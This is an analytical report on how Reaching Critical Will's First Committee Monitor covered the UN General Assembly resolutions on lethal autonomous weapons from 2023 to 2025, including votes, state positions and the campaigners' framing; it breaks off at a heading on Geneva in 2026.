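# Reaching Critical Will's First Committee Monitor and the UN resolutions on autonomous weapons

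## What is the First Committee Monitor, and who writes it?

The First Committee Monitor is a bulletin on disarmament diplomacy at the United Nations. Reaching Critical Will, the disarmament programme of the Women's International League for Peace and Freedom (WILPF), publishes it roughly once a week each autumn, while the General Assembly's First Committee meets in New York. The committee deals with disarmament and international security, and all UN member states sit on it. Most of its subjects are decades old, but the first resolution on autonomous weapons came in 2023, and there has been a new one every year since. Autonomous weapons are weapons that, once activated, select and attack targets without further human action. The Monitor reports on the debate about them as it unfolds, and most of its writers campaign on the weapons they cover.

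### From debate to resolution

Each September the UN General Assembly holds two weeks of general debate and then divides its work among six committees. The First Committee handles disarmament. Under Article 11 of the UN Charter, the Assembly may consider the principles of disarmament and make recommendations to member states and the Security Council. Reaching Critical Will's *UN General Assembly First Committee*, an introduction for newcomers, puts the committee's yearly output at 40 to 50 disarmament resolutions. That number has since grown, and in 2025 the committee sent the Assembly 60 draft resolutions and four draft decisions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the First Committee* (2025).

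One of the sixty was L.41, a text on autonomous weapons that followed a typical path. The committee met on 3 October to organise its work and began its general debate, in which delegations may speak on anything on the agenda, on 8 October. Under the UN General Assembly's *Provisional programme of work and timetable of the First Committee for 2025* (2025), delegations were asked to keep to eight minutes, or twelve when speaking for a group of states. Sponsors had to table their drafts by noon on 15 October, two days before the general debate ended. Thematic discussion, which goes subject by subject with three minutes a speaker, ran until 28 October. Sponsors can still adjust their wording after the tabling deadline, and L.41 went to the Assembly "as orally corrected".

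The last phase, which the UN calls "action", lasted from 30 October to 6 November. Some drafts pass without a vote. On others, a state requests a vote on the whole text or on a single paragraph (a paragraph vote), and delegations may give their reasons in an explanation of vote. The chair opens the voting machine, delegates check their choice on a display board, the machine locks and the chair reads out the totals. One vote in a United Nations transcript of the 2025 session was 169 in favour and 3 against, with 2 abstentions.

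The committee's approval is a recommendation. A draft becomes a resolution with a permanent number only after the full Assembly votes on it in plenary. The Assembly voted on the 2024 text on autonomous weapons on 2 December, with 166 states in favour, 3 against and 15 abstaining (Human Rights Watch, 2024). The text became resolution 79/62, the 62nd of the Assembly's 79th session. The same states vote at both stages, but the totals can differ. In 2025, a text on a nuclear-weapon-free Middle East received 171 votes in favour in the committee and 173 in plenary, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Draft Resolutions, Voting Results, and Explanations of Vote from First Committee 2025* (2025). Three states voted against and three abstained both times, so two more states evidently took part in the plenary vote.

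A draft resolution needs only a majority to pass. *3 November 2003*, one of the Monitor's early editorials (Tyson, 2003), describes how Japan spent the 2003 session trying to win unanimous support for a draft on the illicit trade in small arms. The United States voted against it on the last day, but the draft still passed by 167 votes to 1.

A majority vote has limited effect, though, because General Assembly resolutions on disarmament do not legally bind states, and nothing in L.41 obliges a government to change a weapons programme. Reaching Critical Will argues that such resolutions can still be "normative", because they point to emerging standards of conduct and put each government's position on record. In L.41, the Assembly "encourages" states to hold further exchanges, "stresses" an urgent need and "calls upon" the parties to a treaty to finish work already under way. It "decides" only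 to put autonomous weapons on its own agenda for 2026. The Assembly can instruct the UN's own machinery, and it did so to more effect in the two earlier resolutions. The 2023 resolution had the Secretary-General collect governments' views, and the 2024 resolution led to informal consultations in New York in May 2025, open to all UN members.

### Autonomous weapons and the consensus rule

UN documents use the term "lethal autonomous weapons systems", but loosely. L.41 has "lethal" in its title, mostly drops the word afterwards and contains no definition. Autonomous weapons select their own targets. A drone is not autonomous in this sense if a remote pilot steers it and decides what to hit, and the Monitor has a separate column for armed drones. Countries are already developing and using weapons that choose targets and fire without human intervention, according to The Express Tribune's *UN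 agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). Associated Press' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) is more cautious, attributing to activists the claim that autonomous drones have appeared in some conflict zones and adding that they have not been widely deployed.

Governments had been discussing autonomous weapons for a decade before a resolution on them reached the First Committee. They met in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that covers weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. The CCW's fourth protocol banned blinding lasers before armies used them widely. In a short paper addressed to the treaty's parties, the International Committee of the Red Cross cites this precedent in its case for early action on autonomous weapons (ICRC, 2026). The talks take place in a Group of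 Governmental Experts. Its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, revises a "rolling text" of possible elements for an agreement as the talks proceed.

The CCW's parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. In January 2024 Human Rights Watch (2024) complained that "a handful of major military powers" had repeatedly used this rule to block negotiations on a treaty. The November 2023 mandate of the CCW's expert group reflects that resistance. It gave the experts up to 20 days of meetings over two years to formulate elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a binding protocol or something weaker. Before the CCW's Review Conference in November 2026, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that negotiations begin. The Associated Press reported that the conference instead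 agreed to two more years of talks, with no commitment to binding rules.

One or a few objectors cannot block a decision in the General Assembly, which was its main attraction for states that wanted faster progress. Governments outside the CCW can attend the expert group only as observers, but they speak and vote like everyone else in the First Committee. Haiti, Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati and Vanuatu, none of them parties at the time, all addressed the subject there in October 2023, some for the first time. The Assembly can also cover a wider range of issues. Before the New York consultations, Reuters' *'Killer robot' talks at UN continues as regulation lags* noted that they would include ethical and human rights questions that the CCW leaves aside. Many of the governments and organisations that wrote to the Secretary-General under the 2023 resolution were frustrated that the expert group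 had achieved so little, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Moves to Expand Autonomous Weapons Discussions*.

The Geneva talks could produce law, but only if Russia and the United States accept it. The General Assembly in New York can act without their consent, but its resolutions aren't binding. Most supporters of the resolutions have therefore treated them as a way to advance the Geneva talks. Belgium co-sponsored the 2023 draft and spoke in support of the expert group the same week. In L.41 the Assembly asked the CCW's parties to complete their elements "with a view to future negotiations". The campaign Stop Killer Robots (2026) advised governments last August to use the First Committee to declare their intention to negotiate, and then to seek a mandate for a protocol at the Review Conference a few weeks later.

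### The Monitor since 2003

WILPF set up Reaching Critical Will in 1999 to bring activists into the UN's work on nuclear disarmament, and it has reported from the First Committee since 2002. The Monitor itself seems to have started in 2003, because the 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions form volumes 21, 22 and 23. This inference assumes one volume a year, but it fits the editorial of 3 November 2003, which introduced its edition as the last in a series of five.

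The First Committee Monitor began as a joint project. Tyson (2003), in *13 October 2003*, described faith-based organisations, a legal group, a relief group, a disarmament coalition and a women's peace group meeting every week across from the UN to plan their coverage. Tyson (2004), in *4 October 2004*, called the Monitor a newsletter produced by the NGO Working Group on the First Committee and edited by WILPF. Reaching Critical Will's *Preview Edition* (2011) still credited the working group. By 2023 the closing page listed only Reaching Critical Will as producer, although outside organisations continued to supply many of the articles.

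The Monitor has always depended on access to meetings and documents. Tyson (2004), in *18 October 2004*, described NGO staff who spent whole weekends tracking down statements, drafts and notes from the previous week. In October 2003 the committee excluded NGOs from informal sessions on its own reform, so the Monitor had to cover that subject without having heard the discussion. Any account that relies on public meetings has the same limit, because readers learn of a bargain over wording between two delegations only if someone talks about it afterwards.

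The weekly schedule has hardly changed. Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2024) lists six editions for 2024, published on 4 October and then every Saturday from 12 October to 9 November. Each opens with an editorial, followed by columns on single subjects.

A good example is volume 21, number 3, of Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor* (2023), dated 14 October. It covers the second week of that year's general debate in 37 pages, with an editorial, sixteen columns and an open letter calling for a special session of the General Assembly on disarmament. Nine of the columns are on subjects not covered below, including nuclear and biological weapons, landmines, cluster munitions, small arms and the environment. The following selection gives an idea of who writes for the *Monitor*.

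| Subject | First page | Author | Organisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Editorial | 1 | Ray Acheson | Reaching Critical Will |
| Chemical weapons | 15 | Clara Palmisano | Reaching Critical Will |
| Autonomous weapon systems | 16 | Catherine Connolly | Stop Killer Robots |
| Cyber | 18 | Paul Meyer | ICT4Peace |
| Outer space | 19 | Jessica West | Project Ploughshares |
| Explosive weapons in populated areas | 20 | Katherine Young | International Network on Explosive Weapons |
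| Gender and intersectionality | 31 | Emma Bjertén | Reaching Critical Will |
| Youth and education | 34 | Matthew Breay Bolton and four co-authors | Pace University |

The editorial and the columns are different kinds of writing. Acheson's eight-page editorial that week argued a position on the Hamas attack of 7 October, Israel's response and the conduct of Western governments. Connolly's column, which took up less than two pages, went through the week's statements on autonomous weapons state by state, including Kiribati's, with quotations.

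### Who writes the autonomous weapons column

Connolly wrote for Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of more than 250 non-governmental organisations in 70 countries, according to Human Rights Watch, one of its co-founders. The coalition wants a treaty, and the column ended with its statement to the committee and its appeal to governments to launch negotiations, so Connolly's organisation took part in the debate that the column covered. This is normal in the Monitor. In the same edition, Jessica West reported on a civil society statement about outer space that West had delivered, and Paul Meyer judged a joint statement by nine NGOs to be the week's most powerful on cyber security.

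Connolly's byline identifies who wrote the autonomous weapons column in one edition, but it does not show that Connolly, or even the same campaign, has supplied the column every year. The masthead lists Acheson as editor but no regular columnists, and for 2025 Reaching Critical Will (2025) credited the contents only to "experts across issues". The editorials are easier to attribute. Rhianna Tyson wrote the 2003 and 2004 editorials mentioned above, and Acheson wrote those of October 2023, 25 October 2025 and 1 November 2025.

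This matters less than it might for judging the column's viewpoint, because the publisher and the campaign overlap, so a column by Reaching Critical Will's own staff would come from the same movement. Staff of Reaching Critical Will have served on the steering committee of Stop Killer Robots, according to the programme's *Who we are*. The staff list in WILPF's *Advancing Peace through Feminist Activism for Disarmament and Demilitarisation* confirms that the Monitor's editor is also the programme's director. WILPF also coordinates the civil society statements to the First Committee, some of which the Monitor's columnists then report.

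### The publisher's declared position

On the last page of the October 2023 edition, Reaching Critical Will openly states that it works for disarmament and "the prohibition of many different weapon systems", opposes militarism and military spending, and examines weapons "with a feminist lens". It describes itself as an active participant in the First Committee, offering analysis and advocacy to diplomats. It works on autonomous weapons through the Stop Killer Robots campaign, which told the committee in 2025 that states must heed the call to negotiate a legally binding instrument by 2026.

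The editorials take stronger positions than most of the governments they praise. In October 2025 Mexico introduced a draft on keeping humans in control of the systems that command nuclear weapons. Acheson (2025), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 4*, urged every state to support it, but objected that the text left open the possibility that AI could be useful in disarmament and did not clearly rule out AI in nuclear command. When the session closed, Reaching Critical Will's *UNGA First Committee concludes its 80th session* (2025) blamed the "most militarised states in the world" for the threat to multilateral diplomacy.

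The 2023 edition has a cover line offering "civil society perspectives" on the committee and a note at the back that the views inside are not necessarily those of Reaching Critical Will or WILPF. Both descriptions fit the columns. Readers can check a delegate's words against the full statement, which Reaching Critical Will usually posts online, but the columnist chooses which passages to quote. Connolly's column of 14 October 2023 spends several paragraphs quoting states that wanted new law, but covers Belgium, Brazil, Israel and France, which backed further work in the Geneva expert group, in a single sentence without quoting them.

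## How did the Monitor report the first resolution in 2023?

Reaching Critical Will backed the first resolution on autonomous weapons before Austria had tabled it. In *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 21, No. 1*, published on 1 October, Acheson (2023) urged all delegations to co-sponsor the coming draft and vote for it. Two weeks later, Catherine Connolly described the draft and the week's statements on the subject in her column. Acheson welcomed the result in an editorial on 4 November, three days after the committee's vote. These pieces explain well why supporters wanted the resolution but give little idea of why some governments opposed it.

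### The run-up to Austria's draft

At the 2022 session of the First Committee, 70 states delivered a joint statement on autonomous weapons. Acheson (2023), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 21, No. 5*, later counted the statement as part of the momentum behind the resolution. The Netherlands, Costa Rica, Luxembourg, and Trinidad and Tobago hosted conferences in 2023. By that October, 100 states had declared support for negotiating new law, according to Acheson (2023), in *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 21, No. 2*.

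The UN Secretary-General had proposed a treaty on autonomous weapons in his policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, and wanted governments to finish it by 2026. The treaty would ban those that work without human control or oversight and cannot comply with international humanitarian law (the law governing conduct in war), and it would regulate all others. On 5 October 2023, he and the president of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) jointly appealed for new rules, describing the autonomous targeting of humans by machines as "a moral line that we must not cross".

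In a September briefing, the campaign Stop Killer Robots (2023) argued that ten years of international discussion had produced no concrete outcomes and that a General Assembly resolution was now vital. Austria tabled draft resolution L.56 on 11 October.

The Monitor's early descriptions of the draft varied. On 1 October Acheson wrote that it called for "international consultations" and was a key step towards a treaty. Six days later Acheson named eleven sponsors and wrote that the Secretary-General would collect views from governments, international organisations, academics, industry and civil society and then write a report. The later description is closer to the text that the Assembly adopted, which provides for no meetings outside the Assembly's own session.

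### Connolly's column of 14 October

The column in Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 21, No. 3* (2023) opens with the draft resolution, which Connolly called historic and said had a "cross-regional and growing list of cosponsors". Before turning to governments' views, Connolly quoted three others who favoured prohibitions or new law. The ICRC told the committee it was hard to imagine a realistic combat situation in which using an autonomous weapon against a person would not carry a significant risk of breaking humanitarian law. The Holy See called machines that kill autonomously morally abhorrent and welcomed the 2026 target. Adedeji Ebo, a senior UN disarmament official, said states should consider how to prohibit such weapons.

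Connolly then listed six delegations that supported new international rules: Kiribati, Equatorial Guinea, Venezuela, Colombia, Haiti and Palestine. Kiribati wanted bans on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on systems designed or used to target people. Equatorial Guinea asked for binding rules that would preserve "a sufficient degree of human control", and Palestine called for a complete ban on weapons that humans cannot meaningfully control. Costa Rica, one of the sponsors, argued that algorithms cannot act with a sense of morality or human dignity.

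Connolly's single sentence on Belgium, Brazil, Israel and France, which backed the Geneva experts, is accurate but can mislead, because states could support both the Geneva experts and the draft. Belgium was one of the sponsors of L.56, and Belgium, Brazil and France all voted for it on 1 November, while Israel abstained. States could also prefer Geneva and want new law. Argentina and Pakistan both wanted a binding protocol negotiated under the CCW and voted for the resolution.

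In a separate paragraph, Connolly cited the speeches by Haiti, Equatorial Guinea, Kiribati and Vanuatu as evidence that discussions should include views from beyond the CCW's parties. This was also a central argument for L.56, under which every UN member could submit its views. Stop Killer Robots (2023) made the same case in an October briefing and recommended the Assembly as a forum where states from all regions could contribute. Three of the four states had also called for new law, so hearing from states outside the CCW seemed likely to strengthen the campaign's side. Connolly did not report what Vanuatu had argued.

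However, these four speeches show only that governments outside the CCW had opinions on the subject, not that they had been shut out of the talks in Geneva. Brazil, which chaired the expert group in 2022 and 2023, later told the committee that observer states, the ICRC and NGOs all took an active part in the group.

### What resolution 78/241 does

The full text of the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2023) is less than two pages long. Its nine preambular paragraphs set out principles and background, and its four operative paragraphs contain the Assembly's requests and decisions.

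In the preamble, the Assembly affirms that international law applies to autonomous weapons, in particular the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. It recognises that new technologies might help protect civilians in some circumstances. Its concerns include an arms race, a lower threshold for conflict and the spread of these weapons to armed groups and other non-state actors. It welcomes the "ongoing and valuable work" of the Geneva experts and notes a Human Rights Council resolution on military technology and the conferences held in 2023.

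In the first operative paragraph, the Assembly stresses an urgent need to address the problem, "in particular through" the Geneva group. In the second, it asks the Secretary-General to seek the views of member and observer states, including on "the role of humans in the use of force", and to submit a report reflecting the full range of those views. In the third, it also invites views from international and regional organisations, the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, to be included in an annex. In the fourth, it puts autonomous weapons on its agenda for the following year.

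Connolly described the request for views correctly but left out the text's references to the Geneva group, which were very important to governments wary of a rival forum. Connolly also wrote that the Secretary-General would submit a report "on the way forward". The Assembly asked only for a report on governments' views, although one of the questions to governments was how to address the challenges. Acheson's editorial of 7 October, published before the draft was tabled, uses the same phrase in an almost identical sentence. Türkiye later thanked the sponsors for amendments that emphasised the CCW's role, so both writers may have relied on an earlier version of the text or a summary of one.

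The resolution does not mandate negotiations or call for a treaty, a ban or a moratorium. It mentions the Secretary-General's *New Agenda for Peace* but omits its 2026 deadline. It also does not define autonomous weapons or require human control over them. Governments could therefore vote for the resolution while opposing a treaty, as several did.

### The objections

The objections appear in the verbatim record of the vote, the UN General Assembly's *First Committee, 28th meeting* (2023). Russia spoke first on the draft and made the most complete case against it. Its delegate called the Geneva group the "only and best forum" for the subject and said the draft was aimed at undermining it. He argued that all the key states that research and use such systems took part in Geneva, that the group balanced humanitarian concerns against legitimate defence interests, and that moving the subject to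 the UN would divide the discussion.

Russia also objected to the draft's substance. Its delegate said the draft dwelt on the dangers of autonomous weapons and ignored their advantages. He argued that they can make fewer errors than human operators and are useful in defence, counter-terrorism and dealing with mines. He also said that existing humanitarian law fully covered them and needed no adaptation. Russia therefore opposed negotiating any treaty or moratorium, in any forum.

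The complaint about one-sidedness is only partly fair. The preamble acknowledges possible benefits to civilians, but it does not include Russia's stronger claim that these weapons can outperform human operators.

Russia announced that it would vote against four individual paragraphs as well as the whole text:

| Paragraph | What the Assembly does in it |
|---|---|
| Preamble, sixth | Notes a Human Rights Council resolution on new military technologies |
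| Preamble, seventh | Acknowledges international and regional conferences held outside the CCW |
| Operative, third | Invites views from organisations, civil society, scientists and industry |
| Operative, fourth | Puts the subject on its agenda for the next session |

Russia's delegate did not explain each choice, but all four paragraphs either give a role to other bodies or participants or bring the subject back to the Assembly. Russia only abstained on the request for governments' own views. Iran abstained on the whole draft and explained its reservations about the two preambular paragraphs. It considered human rights out of place in the First Committee and would not endorse an event that had excluded some states.

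India also voted against the draft. Its delegate said the CCW was the right place to balance military necessity with humanitarian needs, and that a parallel process would duplicate effort. India wanted the experts to agree first on what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon. It objected to broadening the discussion beyond "lethal" systems and to concepts such as regional stability, on which it said there was no agreement.

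Other governments were also concerned that the 2023 text, like the later L.41, mostly drops the word "lethal" after the title. China argued that the draft confused two different concepts, and Israel warned that dropping lethality would widen the debate and slow it down. Both abstained. China's position was otherwise far from Russia's, because it supported an eventual treaty banning fully autonomous weapons once states had agreed on definitions.

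### How supporters answered

Austria did not reply at that meeting. When Germany began to speak about its own draft on ammunition, the chair said that a main sponsor should not explain its position on its own text. The sponsors' answer is therefore easiest to find in L.56's praise for the Geneva group and its instruction to work "in particular" through that group. Poland, which considered the CCW the most appropriate forum, called this link to Geneva satisfactory. Türkiye appreciated the added emphasis on the CCW but still saw a risk of a competing process, and abstained.

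Other supporters argued that a wider debate could help the Geneva talks. Brazil thought the experts might benefit from "fresher views coming from a wider audience", and Pakistan saw room for other UN bodies to play a complementary role. Indonesia welcomed a dialogue that would include states outside the CCW. Egypt was more critical of the existing talks, saying they had made minimal progress because some states believed they could keep absolute dominance in the technology and so resisted fair rules.

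Delegates disagreed about how much the Geneva talks had achieved. Russia pointed to the group's substantive reports. Japan cited the experts' agreement that states must not use autonomous weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law. This adds little to states' existing obligations, so it is consistent with both Russia's view that the group was working and Egypt's complaint about results.

The United States and Australia voted in favour because they thought the Secretary-General's report could contribute to the work in Geneva, but they opposed a parallel process and said it was not the right time to negotiate a treaty. They preferred their joint proposal with Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, which would first clarify how existing law applies. South Korea also voted in favour but warned against an "arbitrary deadline". L.56 did not contain a deadline.

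The dispute over forums had immediate practical importance. Reaching Critical Will's *November 2023 E-News* (2023) reported that the CCW's parties were due to meet on 15–17 November to set the expert group's next mandate. They agreed on a new mandate that month, so the committee's vote did not stop the Geneva talks. Russia's fear of a second forum proved better founded over time, since the Assembly kept the subject on its agenda and the next resolution led to consultations in New York.

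### Acheson's verdict after the vote

In the editorial of 4 November, Acheson called the result a "slam-dunk adoption", with 164 votes in favour, and saw it as a sign that most governments could still agree on some fundamentals. The editorial is mainly about Gaza and Ukraine, and its passage on autonomous weapons is short. Acheson named Russia and Israel as states that withheld support and accused both of having opposed meaningful action in Geneva for years. Acheson also reported that neither wanted work on the subject in the General Assembly, which matches what both delegations said. But the editorial omits their arguments about existing law and does not mention India, even though India voted against the text and Israel only abstained.

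The Monitor's treatment of the United States also changed. On 7 October, Acheson listed it with Russia and Israel among the main countries refusing action in Geneva, and said it was hypocritical for American diplomats to complain of stagnation there. The editorial after the vote does not discuss the American yes vote or the conditions attached to it, which explain how the United States could resist a treaty in Geneva and support L.56 in New York.

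Stop Killer Robots' *164 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2023) took the vote as a step towards new law and as evidence of a widespread desire for progress towards it. That interpretation fits Egypt and Pakistan better than the United States or Australia. Acheson was more careful and acknowledged that divisions among the resolution's supporters would make a treaty difficult to negotiate. After the full Assembly adopted the text in December, Human Rights Watch urged the states that had approved it to promote treaty negotiations, which the resolution had not asked them to do.

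Readers could look for the opponents' reasons in the explanations of vote that Reaching Critical Will (2023) posted on its website.

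## How did its coverage follow the issue from 2024 to 2026?

The report that the Assembly requested in 2023 appeared in July 2024, and Austria based its second resolution on it. In the Monitor, Acheson supported that resolution as a small step and blamed nuclear-armed states for weakening it. A year later, in the two editorials before the vote on the third resolution, Acheson wrote about military AI in general and did not mention the draft.

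### The Secretary-General's report

Secretary-General António Guterres issued the report as document A/79/88. According to its opening summary, the report covers definitions of autonomous weapons, their dangers and possible benefits, the talks so far, next steps and Guterres's own conclusions. WFUNA's *WIMUN New York 2026 Study Guide* (2025) reproduces this opening summary for students in a mock First Committee. The report's summary of views draws only on submissions from member and observer states.

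Governments disagreed about where to negotiate as well as about the rules. Some wanted to keep the subject in the CCW, while others preferred to work towards a treaty elsewhere, for instance in the General Assembly, according to Arms Control Today's *Guterres Calls for Autonomous Weapons Controls*. The article also cites a Stop Killer Robots count in which 47 of the 58 submissions from states or groups of states supported some form of prohibition or regulation. The campaign listed China, India, Israel, Japan, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States as opposed to a treaty or undecided.

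"Some form of prohibition or regulation" covers a wide range of positions, so not all of the 47 are committed to negotiating a treaty. Governments are also hard to classify. China, for example, is on the other list even though in 2023 it had backed an eventual ban.

Guterres wanted a binding "two-tier" treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. In its 2024 resolution, the Assembly took note of his repeated calls for a treaty but did not endorse them.

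Acheson (2024) used the report to argue for more talks in an editorial of 12 October, *Genocide, Nuclear War, and AI Weapons Aren't Normal. Let's Shut It Down*. Acheson urged all states to co-sponsor and vote for a resolution setting up consultations through the General Assembly, and argued that these would complement the Geneva experts' work by bringing in more states and that the replies to Guterres "clearly show global interest in this topic". The consultations would also cover subjects beyond armed conflict and humanitarian law, including bias, dehumanisation, the arms race and the use of autonomous weapons by police and border forces.

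The replies support the second argument better than the first. The Arms Control Association reported that many of them raised ethical objections that the expert group had not adequately addressed. But the figure of 58 does not show how many replies came from governments outside the CCW, which new consultations would bring in.

### How the 2024 resolution shrank

In resolution 79/62, tabled as L.77 by Austria and 26 co-sponsors, the Assembly mandated two days of open informal consultations in New York in 2025. Participants were to discuss all the views in Guterres's report, including points that the Geneva experts had not yet examined in detail. The consultations were to be held "in full complementarity with" the expert group and support its mandate. According to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024), they were open to all member and observer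 states, as well as international organisations, the ICRC, campaigners, scientists and companies.

The sponsors had wanted a stronger resolution. On 26 October, ten days before the committee's vote, Acheson (2024) wrote in *Fueling Transformation, Not Fire* that Austria's draft would set up four days of consultations and was already "less robust than earlier drafts". The resolution provided for only two days, so either the sponsors later halved the number or Acheson had it wrong. Alexander Kmentt, the Austrian Foreign Ministry's disarmament director and a key figure in the negotiations, told the Arms Control Association that he regretted both the two-day limit and the lack of a more explicit focus on drafting international rules.

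Stop Killer Robots blamed a small number of "highly-militarised states" that had demanded changes. In its statement to the CCW's parties in Geneva that month, Stop Killer Robots (2024) said that most of these states had a vested interest in developing autonomous weapons, and that their efforts had kept the Assembly from mandating treaty negotiations that year. Kmentt's regrets support the claim that the text became weaker, but they don't show that a mandate to negotiate was ever possible.

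Acheson (2024) was more specific about who was responsible. In the session's closing editorial, *From the Ashes of the First Committee*, Acheson accused "most of the nuclear-armed states" of watering down the initiative, and singled out France, the United Kingdom and the United States. Acheson did not quote the earlier drafts or say which state had asked for which change, so readers could not check the accusation from the editorial alone.

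The campaign concluded that states should discuss autonomous weapons in a forum "accessible to all and blockable by none". The General Assembly is already such a forum, but L.77 still lost content there. Its opponents could not have blocked the draft, which passed by 161 votes to 3. The sponsors probably gave up content to keep the support of reluctant governments, which can demand concessions even without a veto.

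Acheson also identified an apparent contradiction in Russia's position. During the committee's dispute over weapons in outer space, the Russian delegation said it was unacceptable to suggest that states would settle for reaffirming existing law. Acheson pointed out that in Geneva, Russia had for years resisted new rules on autonomous weapons by arguing that existing law was sufficient. The comparison shows that Russia had no general objection to new disarmament law, though Russia could answer that space and autonomous weapons raise different legal questions.

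The editorials are only part of the Monitor's coverage. On 2 November, *Multilateralism, Not Militarism* (Acheson, 2024) mentioned autonomous weapons only in passing and spent far more space on nuclear war and outer space. The same edition had a separate column of about two pages on autonomous weapons, compared with twelve pages on nuclear weapons. It also carried *Disability and Diplomacy* (Bolton, 2024), a report on a side event.

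### The New York consultations

Human Rights Watch described the outcome of the 2024 resolution as a new forum under UN auspices, which overstates the significance of a two-day meeting. In the closing editorial, Acheson expressed more modest hopes that the consultations could interest more delegations in the subject, allow a fuller assessment of the risks and "build momentum" for a prohibition.

Stop Killer Robots counted 96 states at the May 2025 consultations, about half the UN's membership. That is fewer than the 128 parties to the CCW, although attending one meeting is not equivalent to joining a treaty. The count does not show how many of the 96 were from outside the CCW, so it is not enough to establish whether the consultations gave a say to governments left out of the Geneva talks.

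The consultations' agenda was Guterres's report, and the campaign had looked forward to discussing ethics and human rights, which were not the main focus in Geneva. The Assembly had asked participants to improve states' understanding of the issues and had given them no treaty text to negotiate. The clearest reference to the consultations in later UN documents is in L.41, the 2025 draft, where the Assembly notes them "with appreciation". The draft did not order a second round but encouraged states to "conduct further exchanges". Stop Killer Robots complained in *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025) that the draft did not specify what form these exchanges should take.

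The Monitor appears only in the autumn, so it could not report on the consultations as they happened. Reaching Critical Will covers other meetings in separate publications, including a bulletin on the CCW. The programme's review of 2025, Acheson (2025), in *December 2025 E-News*, listed "building momentum against autonomous and AI weapons" among its five highlights. But Acheson did not mention the New York consultations in the Monitor's editorials of 25 October and 1 November 2025, though the Monitor had campaigned for them a year earlier.

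### What "future negotiations" meant in 2025

L.41, which became resolution 80/57, deferred more to the CCW talks in Geneva than its predecessor did. Its third operative paragraph calls on the CCW's parties to "work towards completing the set of elements for an instrument", and adds "with a view to future negotiations". The elements are the points the expert group had been collecting in its rolling text, such as what human control over a weapon requires. Under this wording, states would finish the elements before negotiating. The Assembly set no date for either stage and did not specify that the result should be a treaty. Governments that wanted binding rules at once and those that would accept only a political declaration could therefore both vote for the paragraph.

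In 2024, by contrast, the Assembly had urged the CCW's parties to finish their work, preferably by the end of 2025. It also noted Guterres's calls to "urgently conclude" negotiations on a treaty. In L.41, it instead noted his calls to "commence" them and added his remark that the work in Geneva was "moving in the right direction".

The UN General Assembly's printed draft of 14 October named international criminal law among the bodies of law that apply to autonomous weapons, as the 2024 resolution had done. The final resolution, voted on 6 November, names only the UN Charter, humanitarian law and human rights law. Courts try individuals for war crimes under international criminal law, so its removal matters to anyone concerned with who is held responsible for a machine's unlawful attack. But the resolution still stresses the role of humans in ensuring "responsibility and accountability".

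L.41 also took a new approach to states outside the CCW. The 2024 resolution had brought the discussion to New York, where those states could take part. In L.41 the Assembly called for efforts to "further advance the universalization of the Convention", which means persuading them to join. This suits governments that want Geneva to remain the main forum, but it would also bring any new members under the consensus rule.

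Stop Killer Robots called the resolution "extremely disappointing" because it did not reflect a majority's wish to start negotiations. It had made the same complaint in almost the same words the year before. It had been more encouraged in Geneva that September, when 42 states declared they were ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text.

The CCW's parties cut their 2025 annual meeting from three days to one and finished in 31 minutes, Reaching Critical Will reported in its CCW bulletin. They skipped the general debate and set the dates of the expert group's final two sessions, in March and from 31 August to 4 September 2026.

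### The argument over "responsible" military AI

In 2025 the committee also considered two drafts on military AI, one on its general implications for peace and security and the other, from Mexico, on nuclear command. Both passed on 6 November over American and Russian opposition, according to Arms Control Today's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. These debates concern more than autonomous weapons. Software that recommends targets to an officer is military AI, but it is an autonomous weapon only if it is part of a system that can then attack without further human action.

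On 25 October, Acheson (2025) reported in *We Can Build Bunkers for the "Balance of Terror"* that more delegations than ever were worried about AI in nuclear command, "in addition to grave concerns about autonomous weapon systems". Acheson's 1 November editorial, *Tech Won't Save Us* (2025), set out the American and Russian positions.

The United States told the committee that it was integrating AI into its armed forces and that efforts to control AI through the UN or other global bodies were "counterproductive". It rejected "centralized control and global governance over AI" and said that governance must respect national sovereignty. These statements were about AI as a whole, and Acheson quoted no American remarks specifically on autonomous weapons. They still mark a harder line than in 2023, when the United States voted for the first resolution.

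Russia's position had changed less. In Acheson's paraphrase, it saw no convincing arguments for limiting any weapon that uses AI. It also said the principles of humanity, the dictates of public conscience and human rights were not a "sufficient condition" for new restrictions or bans. The first two phrases come from the Martens clause, a long-standing provision of humanitarian law that protects people in situations no treaty covers. Campaigners often cite the clause against autonomous weapons, so Russia was rejecting one of their main legal arguments.

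In the passage, however, Acheson mainly criticized governments that believe they can use military AI "responsibly". Some had called for "harnessing potential while mitigating risks of misuse". Acheson replied that the risks "are inherent to the technology" and gave four reasons. Developers build bias into algorithms, intentionally or not. AI systems "hallucinate" and make other errors. They consume enormous amounts of energy. And where armed forces have used AI, Acheson wrote, it "has aided genocide and war crimes".

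The first two reasons support the argument best, because biased data and software errors can cause harm even when a commander means to obey the law, but they do not show that the harm would be greater than with human decisions alone. Russia had claimed in 2023 that autonomous weapons can make fewer errors than human operators, and Acheson offered no comparison to answer this. Energy use is a problem with AI in general and has little to do with whether a particular weapon is lawful. The record of wartime use can support either side, because a government that favours "responsible" use could blame the armies involved and ask for stricter rules.

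Mexico's objection avoids this dispute. Acheson quoted its delegation as saying that arguments about efficiency reinforce "the vision of more efficient militarization, rather than a preventive approach to conflict". On this view, even a system that worked as intended would be a step in the wrong direction. The sponsors of L.41, including Mexico, nevertheless kept a line in the preamble recognising that new technologies could help protect civilians in some circumstances.

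### Geneva in 2026

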